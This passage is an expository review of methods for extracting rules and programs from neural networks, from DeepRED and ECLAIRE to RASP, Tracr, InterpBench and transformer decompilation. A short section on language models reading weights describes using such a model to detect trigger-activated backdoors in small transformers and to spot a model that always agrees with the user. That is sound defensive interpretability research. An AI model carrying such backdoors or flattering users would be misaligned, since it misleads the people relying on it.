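Limiting the search to fewer candidate rules seems to sacrifice little accuracy, at least on small networks. In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) sorted a unit's inputs by the size of their weights and tested only rules of the form "at least M of the first N". For a unit with 128 inputs, this leaves 8,256 candidates. Rules of similar complexity from CORELS, a program that finds provably optimal rules, were only about 0.7 to 3 percentage points more accurate. But CORELS ran out of memory on a network with only 25 hidden units, trained to recognize DNA promoters.

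Search therefore explains why exhaustive methods failed early. It does not explain why methods with cheap searches also had trouble.

### Rules that multiply from layer to layer

Suppose every unit in a network has four rules with three antecedents each, and every antecedent refers to a unit in the layer below. To describe the output in terms of the inputs, a program replaces each antecedent with the rules for that unit. If the units one layer down have R rules each, one rule with three antecedents becomes R × R × R conjunctions, and four rules become 4R³:

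| Layers combined | Conjunctions | Conditions in each, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 × 4³ = 256 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 × 256³ = 67,108,864 | 27 |

A fourth layer would bring the total to about 10²⁴.

These counts are before simplification, which can greatly reduce them. With 12 binary inputs, only 3¹² = 531,441 different conjunctions exist, so most of the 67 million would be duplicates or contradictions. But the program has to delete these as it goes to avoid running out of memory.

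Zilke's DeepRED, from the 2015 thesis and a 2016 paper, had this problem. It starts at an output unit and learns a decision tree that predicts the output from the last hidden layer. For every test in that tree, such as "the activation of unit 3 is above 0.4", it learns another tree that predicts the test's result from the previous layer, and so on back to the inputs. It then merges the rules two layers at a time, deleting contradictions and redundant conditions after each merge.

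Zilke tried DeepRED on five networks and stopped any run that needed more than 10 gigabytes of memory or 24 hours:

| Task | Units per layer, inputs first | Runs | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data I | 5, 10, 5, 2 | 36 | 11 |
| Artificial data II | 5, 10, 5, 2 | 36 | 23 |
| Letter recognition | 16, 40, 30, 26 | 36 | 26 |
| Handwritten digits | 784, 10, 5, 2 | 21 | 4 |
| Odd number of inputs on | 8, 8, 4, 4, 2, 2, 2 | 12 | 12 |

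About 46% of the runs failed. Of the 65 failed runs, 54 ran out of memory, all during merging. The first network had only five inputs and 15 hidden units, yet 24 of its 36 runs ran out of memory, so a large number of inputs can't explain those failures.

Extraction never failed on the deepest network, which Zilke had built by hand. Most of its units needed only two inputs, so each tree was tiny. Depth is therefore manageable when every unit has a short description, but it becomes a problem when each layer contributes many rules, because merging the layers multiplies them.

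REM-D, which Shams and colleagues introduced in 2021, is an improved version of DeepRED. It uses a newer tree-learning program, C5.0, and saves memory by substituting rules as soon as it extracts them. But it still replaces antecedents one at a time, so its running time can grow exponentially.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, removed the multiplication with an algorithm called ECLAIRE:

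1. Run the training cases through the network and record every hidden layer's activations and the predicted class.
2. For each hidden layer, learn rules that predict the class directly from that layer's activations.
3. For each of these rules, mark which training cases satisfy its whole if-part, then learn rules that predict this mark from the inputs.
4. Pool the input rules from all the layers and let them vote on each new case.

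In the example with four rules of three antecedents, replacing each antecedent separately produced 256 conjunctions. If ECLAIRE needed four input rules to replace each complete if-part, it would produce 16. With C5.0 trees, its running time grows at most in proportion to d × N³ × m, for d hidden layers, N training cases and up to m units per layer. This proven bound is consistent with the hardness results because ECLAIRE guarantees neither the shortest rules nor any particular fidelity. It also extracts no rules linking one hidden layer to the next, so its rules do not show how the layers work together.

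Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared it with REM-D and with a C5.0 tree learned only from the network's answers on the training cases. The table gives fidelity on new cases and the average number of rules:

| Task | Hidden layers | REM-D | ECLAIRE | Tree from answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 64, 32, 16 | 88.2%, 3,337 | 91.4%, 87 | 53.0%, 1 |
| Breast cancer, receptor subtype | 128, 16 | 92.3%, 1,573 | 94.7%, 48 | 93.0%, 22 |
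| Breast cancer, tumour type | 128, 16 | 89.4%, 71 | 89.4%, 30 | 89.3%, 13 |
| MAGIC (particle physics) | 64, 32, 16 | 81.1%, 3,617 | 87.4%, 396 | 85.4%, 58 |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 128, 64, 32, 16, 8 | 87.3%, 1,183 | 94.6%, 1,485 | 94.1%, 151 |
| Letters, 26 classes | 128, 64 | 4.0%, 13,144 | 55.7%, 1,219 | 60.3%, 468 |

In one comparison, the researchers ran every method themselves on a laptop, with a six-hour limit. REM-D needed severe pruning to finish in time on the particle and letter data, and that pruning probably explains much of its low fidelity there.

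REM-D's rule counts were also unstable. On the exclusive-or task, the standard deviation across five training runs was 6,281 rules, almost twice the average, while ECLAIRE's was 16. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that small differences between trees multiply when REM-D combines them. This instability and DeepRED's failures during merging are strong evidence that substitution was an obstacle. ECLAIRE got around it, but its results on letters were still poor.

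### Rule sets that follow the number of units

Craven objected to unit-by-unit methods mainly because their rule sets grow with the size of the network. If two networks compute the same function, but one has 10 hidden units and the other has 100, such a method may produce ten times as many rules for the larger one.

Comparing methods on the same network holds the difficulty of the task fixed. Zilke's network distinguished handwritten zeros from other digits. DeepRED needed 120,426 conditions to match the network's output on about 94% of test images, while a decision tree learned from the network's answers needed eight for about the same fidelity. Almost all of the length of DeepRED's rules therefore came from how it decomposed the network.

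ECLAIRE shows a milder version of the same effect. Except on exclusive-or, it used two to ten times as many rules as the tree learned from answers, and its fidelity was at most 2 percentage points higher. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also found that its rule sets grew with the amount of data and the size of the model. Using half the training cases removed about half the rules and reduced fidelity by no more than half a percentage point, which means many of the rules contributed very little to fidelity.

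The exclusive-or task is an exception. The class depends on whether exactly one of the first two inputs is above one half, and the other eight inputs are irrelevant. Neither of the two relevant inputs predicts the class by itself, so a tree that tests one input at a time finds no useful first split. The hidden layers had combined the two inputs, so ECLAIRE could split on the hidden units' activations instead. Craven's objection is well supported as an explanation of why the rule sets were so long, but a method that ignores the hidden units can miss the rule altogether.

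### Inputs that are not symbols

A single pixel means little by itself, unlike a nucleotide at a known position in DNA. Suppose a network detects a vertical stroke three pixels tall in a 28 × 28 image. A rule for a stroke in one fixed place needs one conjunction of three antecedents. But the stroke could be in any of 28 columns and start in any of 26 rows, so a rule for "a stroke somewhere in the image" needs 728 conjunctions. A rule for a shape made of two strokes could need hundreds of thousands.

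Continuous values cause a separate difficulty. Zilke gives the example of a unit that turns on when one input is at least as large as another. The unit needs only weights of 1 and −1, but a decision tree that compares each input with a fixed number may, in the worst case, need a split for every training example. Detecting edges in an image involves the same kind of comparison, between the brightness of neighbouring pixels.

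Rules about pixels can be short, as the eight-condition tree for zeros shows, but that tree's conditions only test the brightness of particular pixels, so a reader learns little about what makes a digit a zero. Pixels cannot be the main reason for the stall, because DeepRED also failed on networks with five inputs, and REM-D did no better than chance on letters described by 16 numeric features rather than pixels.

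### Short rules in some layers but not others

Odense and d'Avila Garcez set aside the problem of combining layers. They described each layer in terms of the one before it and used the network's real activations as inputs, so errors could not build up across layers. Their main tests used three convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. The networks differed in their activation functions or training, but each had two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 units and an output layer for the ten digits.

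Their search minimized

error + β × complexity

where β sets the penalty for long rules. Complexity is the logarithm of a rule's length when written out as conjunctions, scaled so that the longest possible M-of-N rule scores 1. For a unit with 128 inputs, "at least 3 of 9" scores about 0.06.

The final layer often had compact rules. For digits, with no penalty on complexity, the rules matched the output units on 99.6% of cases at a complexity of 0.7. A small penalty lowered accuracy to 98.7% and complexity to 0.06. It would shrink a typical rule, written out as conjunctions, from roughly 10²⁷ antecedents to about 220. Similarly simple rules reached 99.9% on photographs of faces and 98.8% on pictures of clothing. But the antecedents are hidden units without names, so a reader still has to find out what those units detect.

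The earlier layers were much harder to describe. In two of the three networks, the 128-unit layer was the worst, and no rule of any complexity described it accurately. Odense and d'Avila Garcez think many of its inputs were too weak to include individually but mattered together. Towell and Shavlik had blamed low-weight links for the same kind of error in 1993. Rules could be shorter for the network with tanh units than for the one with ReLUs, perhaps because tanh levels off and leaves fewer inputs with a marginal effect.

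The third network was an autoencoder, whose first three layers learned to reproduce images before the output layer learned to classify them. The paper's abstract lists autoencoders among the networks whose final layers are easy to explain, but its results section reports that no accurate rules of any complexity could be found for this network's final layer. Short rules therefore can't describe every final layer.

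Even the successful rules could disagree with the network on unusual inputs. Odense and d'Avila Garcez altered 1,000 digit images so that the network misclassified all of them. The most complex final-layer rules classified 376 correctly, so they disagreed with the network on at least 37.6% of these images.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez concluded that extraction may be impossible as a general way to explain a network's internal logic, though they allowed that a more thorough search might do better. Their results suggest that many hidden units have no short and accurate M-of-N rule, even in terms of the layer just below. This is a more basic obstacle than the difficulty of combining layers, and one that distributed representations would lead us to expect.

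### Language models that read weights

Two studies from late 2026 gave a network's weights to a language model and asked what the network does. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, to read the weights of tiny transformers. Each transformer had one layer and about 2,000 weights, and assigned each four-token sequence to one of ten classes. Every training step used a different network, so the language model could not memorize the answers.

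A language model learned to multiply a set of weights by a set of activations, the basic step in every unit. Its accuracy stayed near chance for about 2,000 training steps, then jumped to about 92%. But when it had to compute the output of a block of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them in a single pass, its accuracy stuck at 45%. A classifier that ignored the block's weights would score 45.1%, so the model had apparently learned not to use them.

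Kabra and colleagues then split the work between the language model, which made five passes, one for each set of weights, and ordinary code, which applied the nonlinear functions and passed the results along. Accuracy on new networks rose to 99.0%. They concluded that the bottleneck was composing steps, since the language model could already read the weights. The experiment supports this for a single pass of one fairly small language model. However, the method produced only a simulation of the network, which is no more readable than the network itself.

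In a second experiment, Kabra and colleagues had the language model answer questions about a network's weights, such as whether they contained a shortcut for a particular input. They trained it on networks with harmless defects and used its answers to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a trigger token sets off. The model scored 0.93 on the standard type of backdoor, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of backdoored networks from clean ones. Across four types, including two designed to be hard to detect, it scored 0.81. At a setting that caught 94% of standard backdoors, it also flagged 20% of clean networks. Starting from the model that had learned to simulate networks lowered the overall score to 0.73, so learning to simulate a network gave little help in describing it. Kabra and colleagues expect the method to become impractical beyond a few million weights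 unless someone finds a way to compress the weights.

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, used Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model with no special training for the task. The study repeated experiments that Takehi and colleagues had done earlier in 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, adding untrained networks as controls and grading rules fixed in advance. In the reading tests, Claude could not run the networks:

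| Networks | Weights in each | Question | Correct attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Atari players | 13,586 | Which game? | 14 of 20 |
| Four players of simple control tasks | About 1,500 | Which task? | 13 of 40 |
| Three image generators | 28,000 | Which shape? | 9 of 15 |
| Three character-level language models | 7.1 million | Which training language? | 5 of 15 |
| The same three language models | 7.1 million | Which heads copy earlier text? | Main head included in 15 of 15 |
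| Three pairs of Gemma 3 270M models | 100 million | Which one always agrees with the user? | 6 of 6 |

The successes on the two largest kinds of network came from calculation. Claude used a Python session to multiply weight matrices from different layers and work out which attention heads fed into which others. This fits Kabra and colleagues' finding that composing steps becomes manageable when code does it. For the Gemma models, Claude also had the vocabulary and the table that links tokens to activations, so it could identify the heads that copied answer labels such as "A" or "B".

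Claude based other answers on prior expectations. It said "English" for every language model, so its five correct answers on that question don't show that it could identify a model's language. On the control tasks, it usually named whichever well-known task had the same number of inputs and outputs as the network. For two of the Atari games, it found the inputs with the largest weights and matched them to the games' memory maps, which it remembered.

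Claude came closest to extracting a rule when Kundu asked it to repair two networks that were failing at their games. It reported that one always pushed a car to the right, and that the other, which flew a lunar lander, held its vertical speed at zero and barely reacted to height. Kundu confirmed the second description. Along a recorded flight, a unit change in vertical speed affected the main engine about 14 times as much as a unit change in height. But these networks had about 5,000 weights or fewer, and Claude was not working from the weights alone, since the prompt also included the game's source code and a recorded episode.

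## Can extraction recover rules known to be in the network?

Two sets of rules can agree on every case even though only one describes how the network works. Suppose a network sorts lists of digits. It could find each digit's place by counting how many digits in the list are smaller, or it could count the 0s, the 1s and so on, then write out that many of each. Both methods produce the same sorted list, so fidelity can't distinguish between them. But a researcher who already knows which method the network uses can check whether extraction finds it.

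Nobody knows which rules an ordinary trained network contains. In the 1990s, researchers chose tasks with a known rule and checked whether extraction returned it. Since 2023, they have also been able to compile a program directly into a network's weights.

### Repairing damaged rules

Towell and Shavlik took the correct rules for the first two MONK's problems, damaged them, and built networks from the damaged versions with KBANN. Training then had to repair the damage, and extraction had to return the correct rules. They damaged the rules in several ways:

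- They deleted antecedents.
- They added unnecessary antecedents, some of them negated.
- They swapped correct antecedents for unnecessary ones.
- In the first problem, they reversed antecedents, so that a rule required the opposite of what it should.
- In the second problem, they changed "exactly two" to another number, or to "at least" some number.

Each change affected every rule in the set. This gave five versions of the first problem and 15 of the second. For each version, they followed the same procedure:

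1. Train a copy of the network on a small share of the 432 robots.
2. Extract rules from it with both MOFN and SUBSET.
3. Test the network and both sets of rules on all 432 robots.
4. If any of the three makes a mistake, start again with a fresh copy and a slightly larger training set.

They repeated this 25 times and recorded how many training cases the network and each set of rules needed to classify every robot correctly.

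MOFN's rules needed fewer cases than the network did in all but one of the reported versions. MOFN returned the original rules for four of the five versions of the first problem, and added several useless antecedents for the fifth. On the second problem, it extracted the correct rules whenever it learned the concept. SUBSET usually needed more cases than MOFN or the network. On one version of the first problem, SUBSET never succeeded, although the network reliably learned the task from half the robots.

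Towell and Shavlik attributed MOFN's advantage to its removal of weak links, as they had with the DNA data. Where MOFN succeeded before the network did, its rules gave correct answers for robots that the network still got wrong. The experiment therefore shows that MOFN can recover the rule behind the data, which is not quite the same as recovering what the network computes.

In seven of the 15 versions of the second problem, the network could not learn its training cases. It got stuck in a local minimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the error. This happened when a single antecedent was swapped, or when a rule required exactly four or five features or "at least" some number. (Read literally, this list covers at least eight versions.) Towell and Shavlik had hoped that training would override the bad rules. An ordinary network with random starting weights reliably learned the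 second problem from 47% of the robots. Extraction rarely found the correct rules in the networks that got stuck, and the published charts leave those networks out.

### Recovery from random starting weights

Alexander and Mozer tested their weight templates on networks that had no rules to start from. They used the standard training sets, and the extracted rules classified all 432 correctly on both problems. For the second problem, the rules were:

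- Hidden unit 1 turns on if at least two of the six features take their first value.
- Hidden unit 2 turns on if at least three do.
- The output turns on if unit 1 is on and unit 2 is off.

Together these mean "exactly two". No single unit can compute that, because the unit would have to turn on when the count rises from one to two and turn off when the count rises to three.

The extracted rules are far shorter than some that programs learned directly from the same data. In the comparison by Thrun and colleagues, one decision-tree program built a tree with 159 nodes that classified only two-thirds of the robots correctly. But another program, AQ17-DCI, found a short rule without a network. It created an attribute that counts how many features take their first value, and found the rule "the count is 2".

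Alexander and Mozer were less successful on the third problem, which contained deliberate errors. Both the network and its rules misclassified about 12 of the 432 robots.

One of their small logic problems shows why knowing the task's rule is not enough. The output should be on if A and B are both true or if A, B, C and D are all false. In the extracted rules, one hidden unit detects whether any of the four inputs is true, and the output unit negates the result. These rules are logically equivalent to the original definition but have a different form. They may describe how the network works, but we can't confirm that from the task's definition.

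### RASP and Tracr

To know how a network works, researchers can write its program first. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer:

- **Elementwise operations** change the value at each position separately, as a transformer's feedforward layers do.
- **Select** compares pairs of positions and marks those that meet a condition, much as an attention head decides where to look.
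- **Aggregate** averages the values at the marked positions, as an attention head does when it combines information.

This three-line program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input "xacx", it gives:

| Letter | is_x | Letters averaged | frac_prevs |
|---|---|---|---|
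| x | 1 | x | 1 |
| a | 0 | x, a | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | x, a, c | 1/3 |
| x | 1 | x, a, c, x | 1/2 |

Weiss and colleagues worked out how many layers and heads a program needs, but did not produce the weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that does. Its transformers keep a list of numbers at each position, called the residual stream, which every layer can read and add to. For this program the list has 14 entries. Twelve describe the input, and the other two are reserved for is_x and frac_prevs. The compiled model has four layers:

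1. The first attention layer does nothing. It is there only because the design always begins with one.
2. The first feedforward layer checks the letter at each position and writes 1 in the is_x entry if it is "x".
3. The second attention layer gives each selected letter a score of 100 and every other letter a score of 0. After the scores become weights that add up to 1, the selected letters share the attention almost equally. At "c", the head gives a third of its attention to each of x, a and c, averages 1, 0 and 0, and writes 1/3 in the frac_prevs entry.
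4. The second feedforward layer does nothing.

Counting letters takes one more step, because an attention head can only average. For a program that counts how often each letter of "hello" occurs, Tracr adds a marker at the start of the sequence, and the head attends to the marker and every matching letter. It reads 1 from the marker and 0 from the letters, so with w matching letters its output is 1 / (1 + w). A feedforward layer then recovers the count as (1 / output) − 1. For "l", the head's output is 1/3 and the count is 2.

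### Whether trained transformers use the same programs

Weiss and colleagues also trained transformers on eight tasks for which they had written RASP programs. They gave each transformer the number of layers and heads the task's program required. The best transformer reached at least 99.5% accuracy on seven tasks and 96% on the other. They then compared the trained attention patterns with those of the programs.

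On letter counting with a start marker, the patterns closely matched the program's. On reversing a sequence, the head that fetched each letter matched the program, but the network seemed to find the sequence's length in a different way.

Sorting differed most. The RASP program finds each item's place by counting smaller items, which takes two layers. Transformers with one layer averaged 99.0% accuracy, and 99.9% with twice as many heads, compared with 99.8% for the two-layer size. The one-layer transformers spread their attention fairly evenly, which suggests that they counted how often each symbol occurred, the other method in the sorting example above, and did not follow the RASP program, even though it sorts correctly.

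The transformers could learn the intended programs when training rewarded matching the programs' attention patterns as well as giving correct answers. Trained this way, they reached over 99% accuracy on sorting and two other tasks, with attention similar to the programs'.

### Compiled networks and trained ones

KBANN and Tracr both turn symbolic instructions into weights. KBANN then trains the network, so nobody knows exactly which rules it contains afterwards. A Tracr model is not trained, so its program remains an essentially exact description of the model.

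However, Tracr models look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and every variable has its own place in the residual stream. A method could succeed on such a model simply because the answer is easy to see. Lindner and colleagues therefore recommend treating these tests as a minimum standard.

They tried to make the models more realistic by compressing the residual stream, which forces variables to share space. They froze the compiled weights and trained only a compression matrix to match the original model's final output and its activations at every layer. They could shrink the letter-fraction model's residual stream from 14 entries to six without losing accuracy.

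A compressed sorting model also gave almost perfect answers, but its internal activations no longer matched the original model's. The cosine similarity between them stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean a perfect match in direction. The original model has a separate on-off entry for each place an item could move to, while the compressed one seemed to store the place as a single number. Even this very limited training had changed the computation, so the original program was no longer a reliable standard for checking extracted rules.

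### InterpBench

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained new transformers while forcing them to keep a known structure. They assigned each component of a Tracr model to a component of the new transformer, then swapped activations in both models during training. For example, while both models process "xacx", the activations of the component that computes is_x are replaced with those it would have for "aacx". At the last letter, the answer should change from 1/2 to 1/4 in both models. Training penalizes the new transformer if its answer differs from the Tracr model's.

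This was not enough, because components outside the intended circuit could still perform part of the computation. Gupta and colleagues added a second penalty, which applies if swapping the activations of any outside component changes the answer. They trained the main models until both kinds of swap gave the right result on every validation case. The weights of the finished models were distributed much more like those of ordinary transformers.

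The collection has 86 models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to test five methods for finding circuits:

- **ACDC**, which tests connections by intervening on them, was among the best. An earlier evaluation that included Tracr models had found it about equal to subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's components. On InterpBench, ACDC was clearly better.
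- **Edge attribution patching**, which estimates the importance of connections from gradients, did poorly. A version that averages gradients over several points was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

On one model, three of the other four methods beat ACDC. Some gradient-based methods may have done poorly partly because the benchmark's models had unusually small gradients. The intended circuits, which the benchmark treats as the correct answers, may also be incomplete, since setting components outside them to zero changed the models' outputs. However, researchers widely consider this test unreliable.

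Finding a circuit is also easier than recovering a rule. A perfect result for the letter-fraction model would identify the feedforward layer and the attention head, but would not show that they calculate the fraction of x's. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) attempts the harder task of recovering the program itself from compiled models. Researchers still combine compiled programs with more realistic weights, for example in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026).

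### Transformer Programs

In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen restricted a transformer during training so that a program could convert the trained network into readable code, as *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) explains. The code describes the network by design, so there is no separate extraction step that could go wrong.

The restrictions have drawbacks. According to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), these transformers struggle with long inputs and with finding concise programs. Craven's objection to special training also applies here, since the code explains the restricted transformer and not an ordinary one.

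### Recovering programs from ordinary training

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted programs from small transformers with a standard GPT-2 design and standard training. Their method has three main steps:

1. Rewrite the whole transformer as a program in D-RASP, a version of RASP that allows unequal attention weights. The program matches the transformer exactly if a linear operation can replace layer normalization, a step that rescales the activations.
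2. Remove every part of the program that has little effect on the predictions.
3. Where possible, replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple named operations, such as "same letter" or "previous position".

They counted an extraction as successful if, for at least 90% of inputs, the simplified version made the same predictions as the original at every position scored during training.

The second step can greatly shorten a program. The programs extracted from two transformers that found the most frequent letter in a string were originally 56 and 16,201,616 lines long. The second step reduced both to three lines, which average the letters seen so far and choose the most common.

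Success depended on whether a transformer could handle longer inputs than those in its training. Huang and colleagues trained on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested on up to 150:

| Type of task | Handled longer inputs | Programs recovered | Did not handle them | Programs recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as balanced brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

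This fits a conjecture from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) that transformers handle longer inputs on tasks with short RASP-like programs. Huang and colleagues take the failures on the other networks as a sign that those networks contain no short program. This is plausible, but the method can also miss a program that exists, for instance when no linear operation can replace layer normalization, which happened on one of the bracket tasks. Extraction also failed on five networks that did handle longer inputs, so the connection is not complete.

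Some of the results are close to traditional if-then rules. One network learned strings of brackets with at most four open at a time. Its program counts the brackets so far and applies these conditions:

- An opening bracket is allowed if fewer than four are open.
- A closing bracket is allowed if at least one is open.
- The string may end if none are open.

The extraction produced the counting step automatically, but the researchers worked out the conditions from the next step's responses to 11 sample inputs.

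The sorting program differed from both methods described earlier. At each step, it looked for the smallest number larger than the one it had just written. Two networks that copied strings also yielded different programs, one of which relied on groups of three letters.

Nobody wrote these programs in advance, so there is no known program to compare them with, as there is for a Tracr model. The evidence is still stronger than matching outputs alone, because the researchers built each program from the network's parts and tested what happened when they removed the rest. But a program that meets the 90% threshold can be wrong on one input in ten.

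Huang and colleagues think a simple program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, but a language model might contain such programs for particular tasks. One candidate is the program they recovered for copying a string in which no letter repeats. It finds where the current letter appeared earlier, then writes the letter that followed it. Other researchers had already found attention heads that work this way, called induction heads, in real language models.
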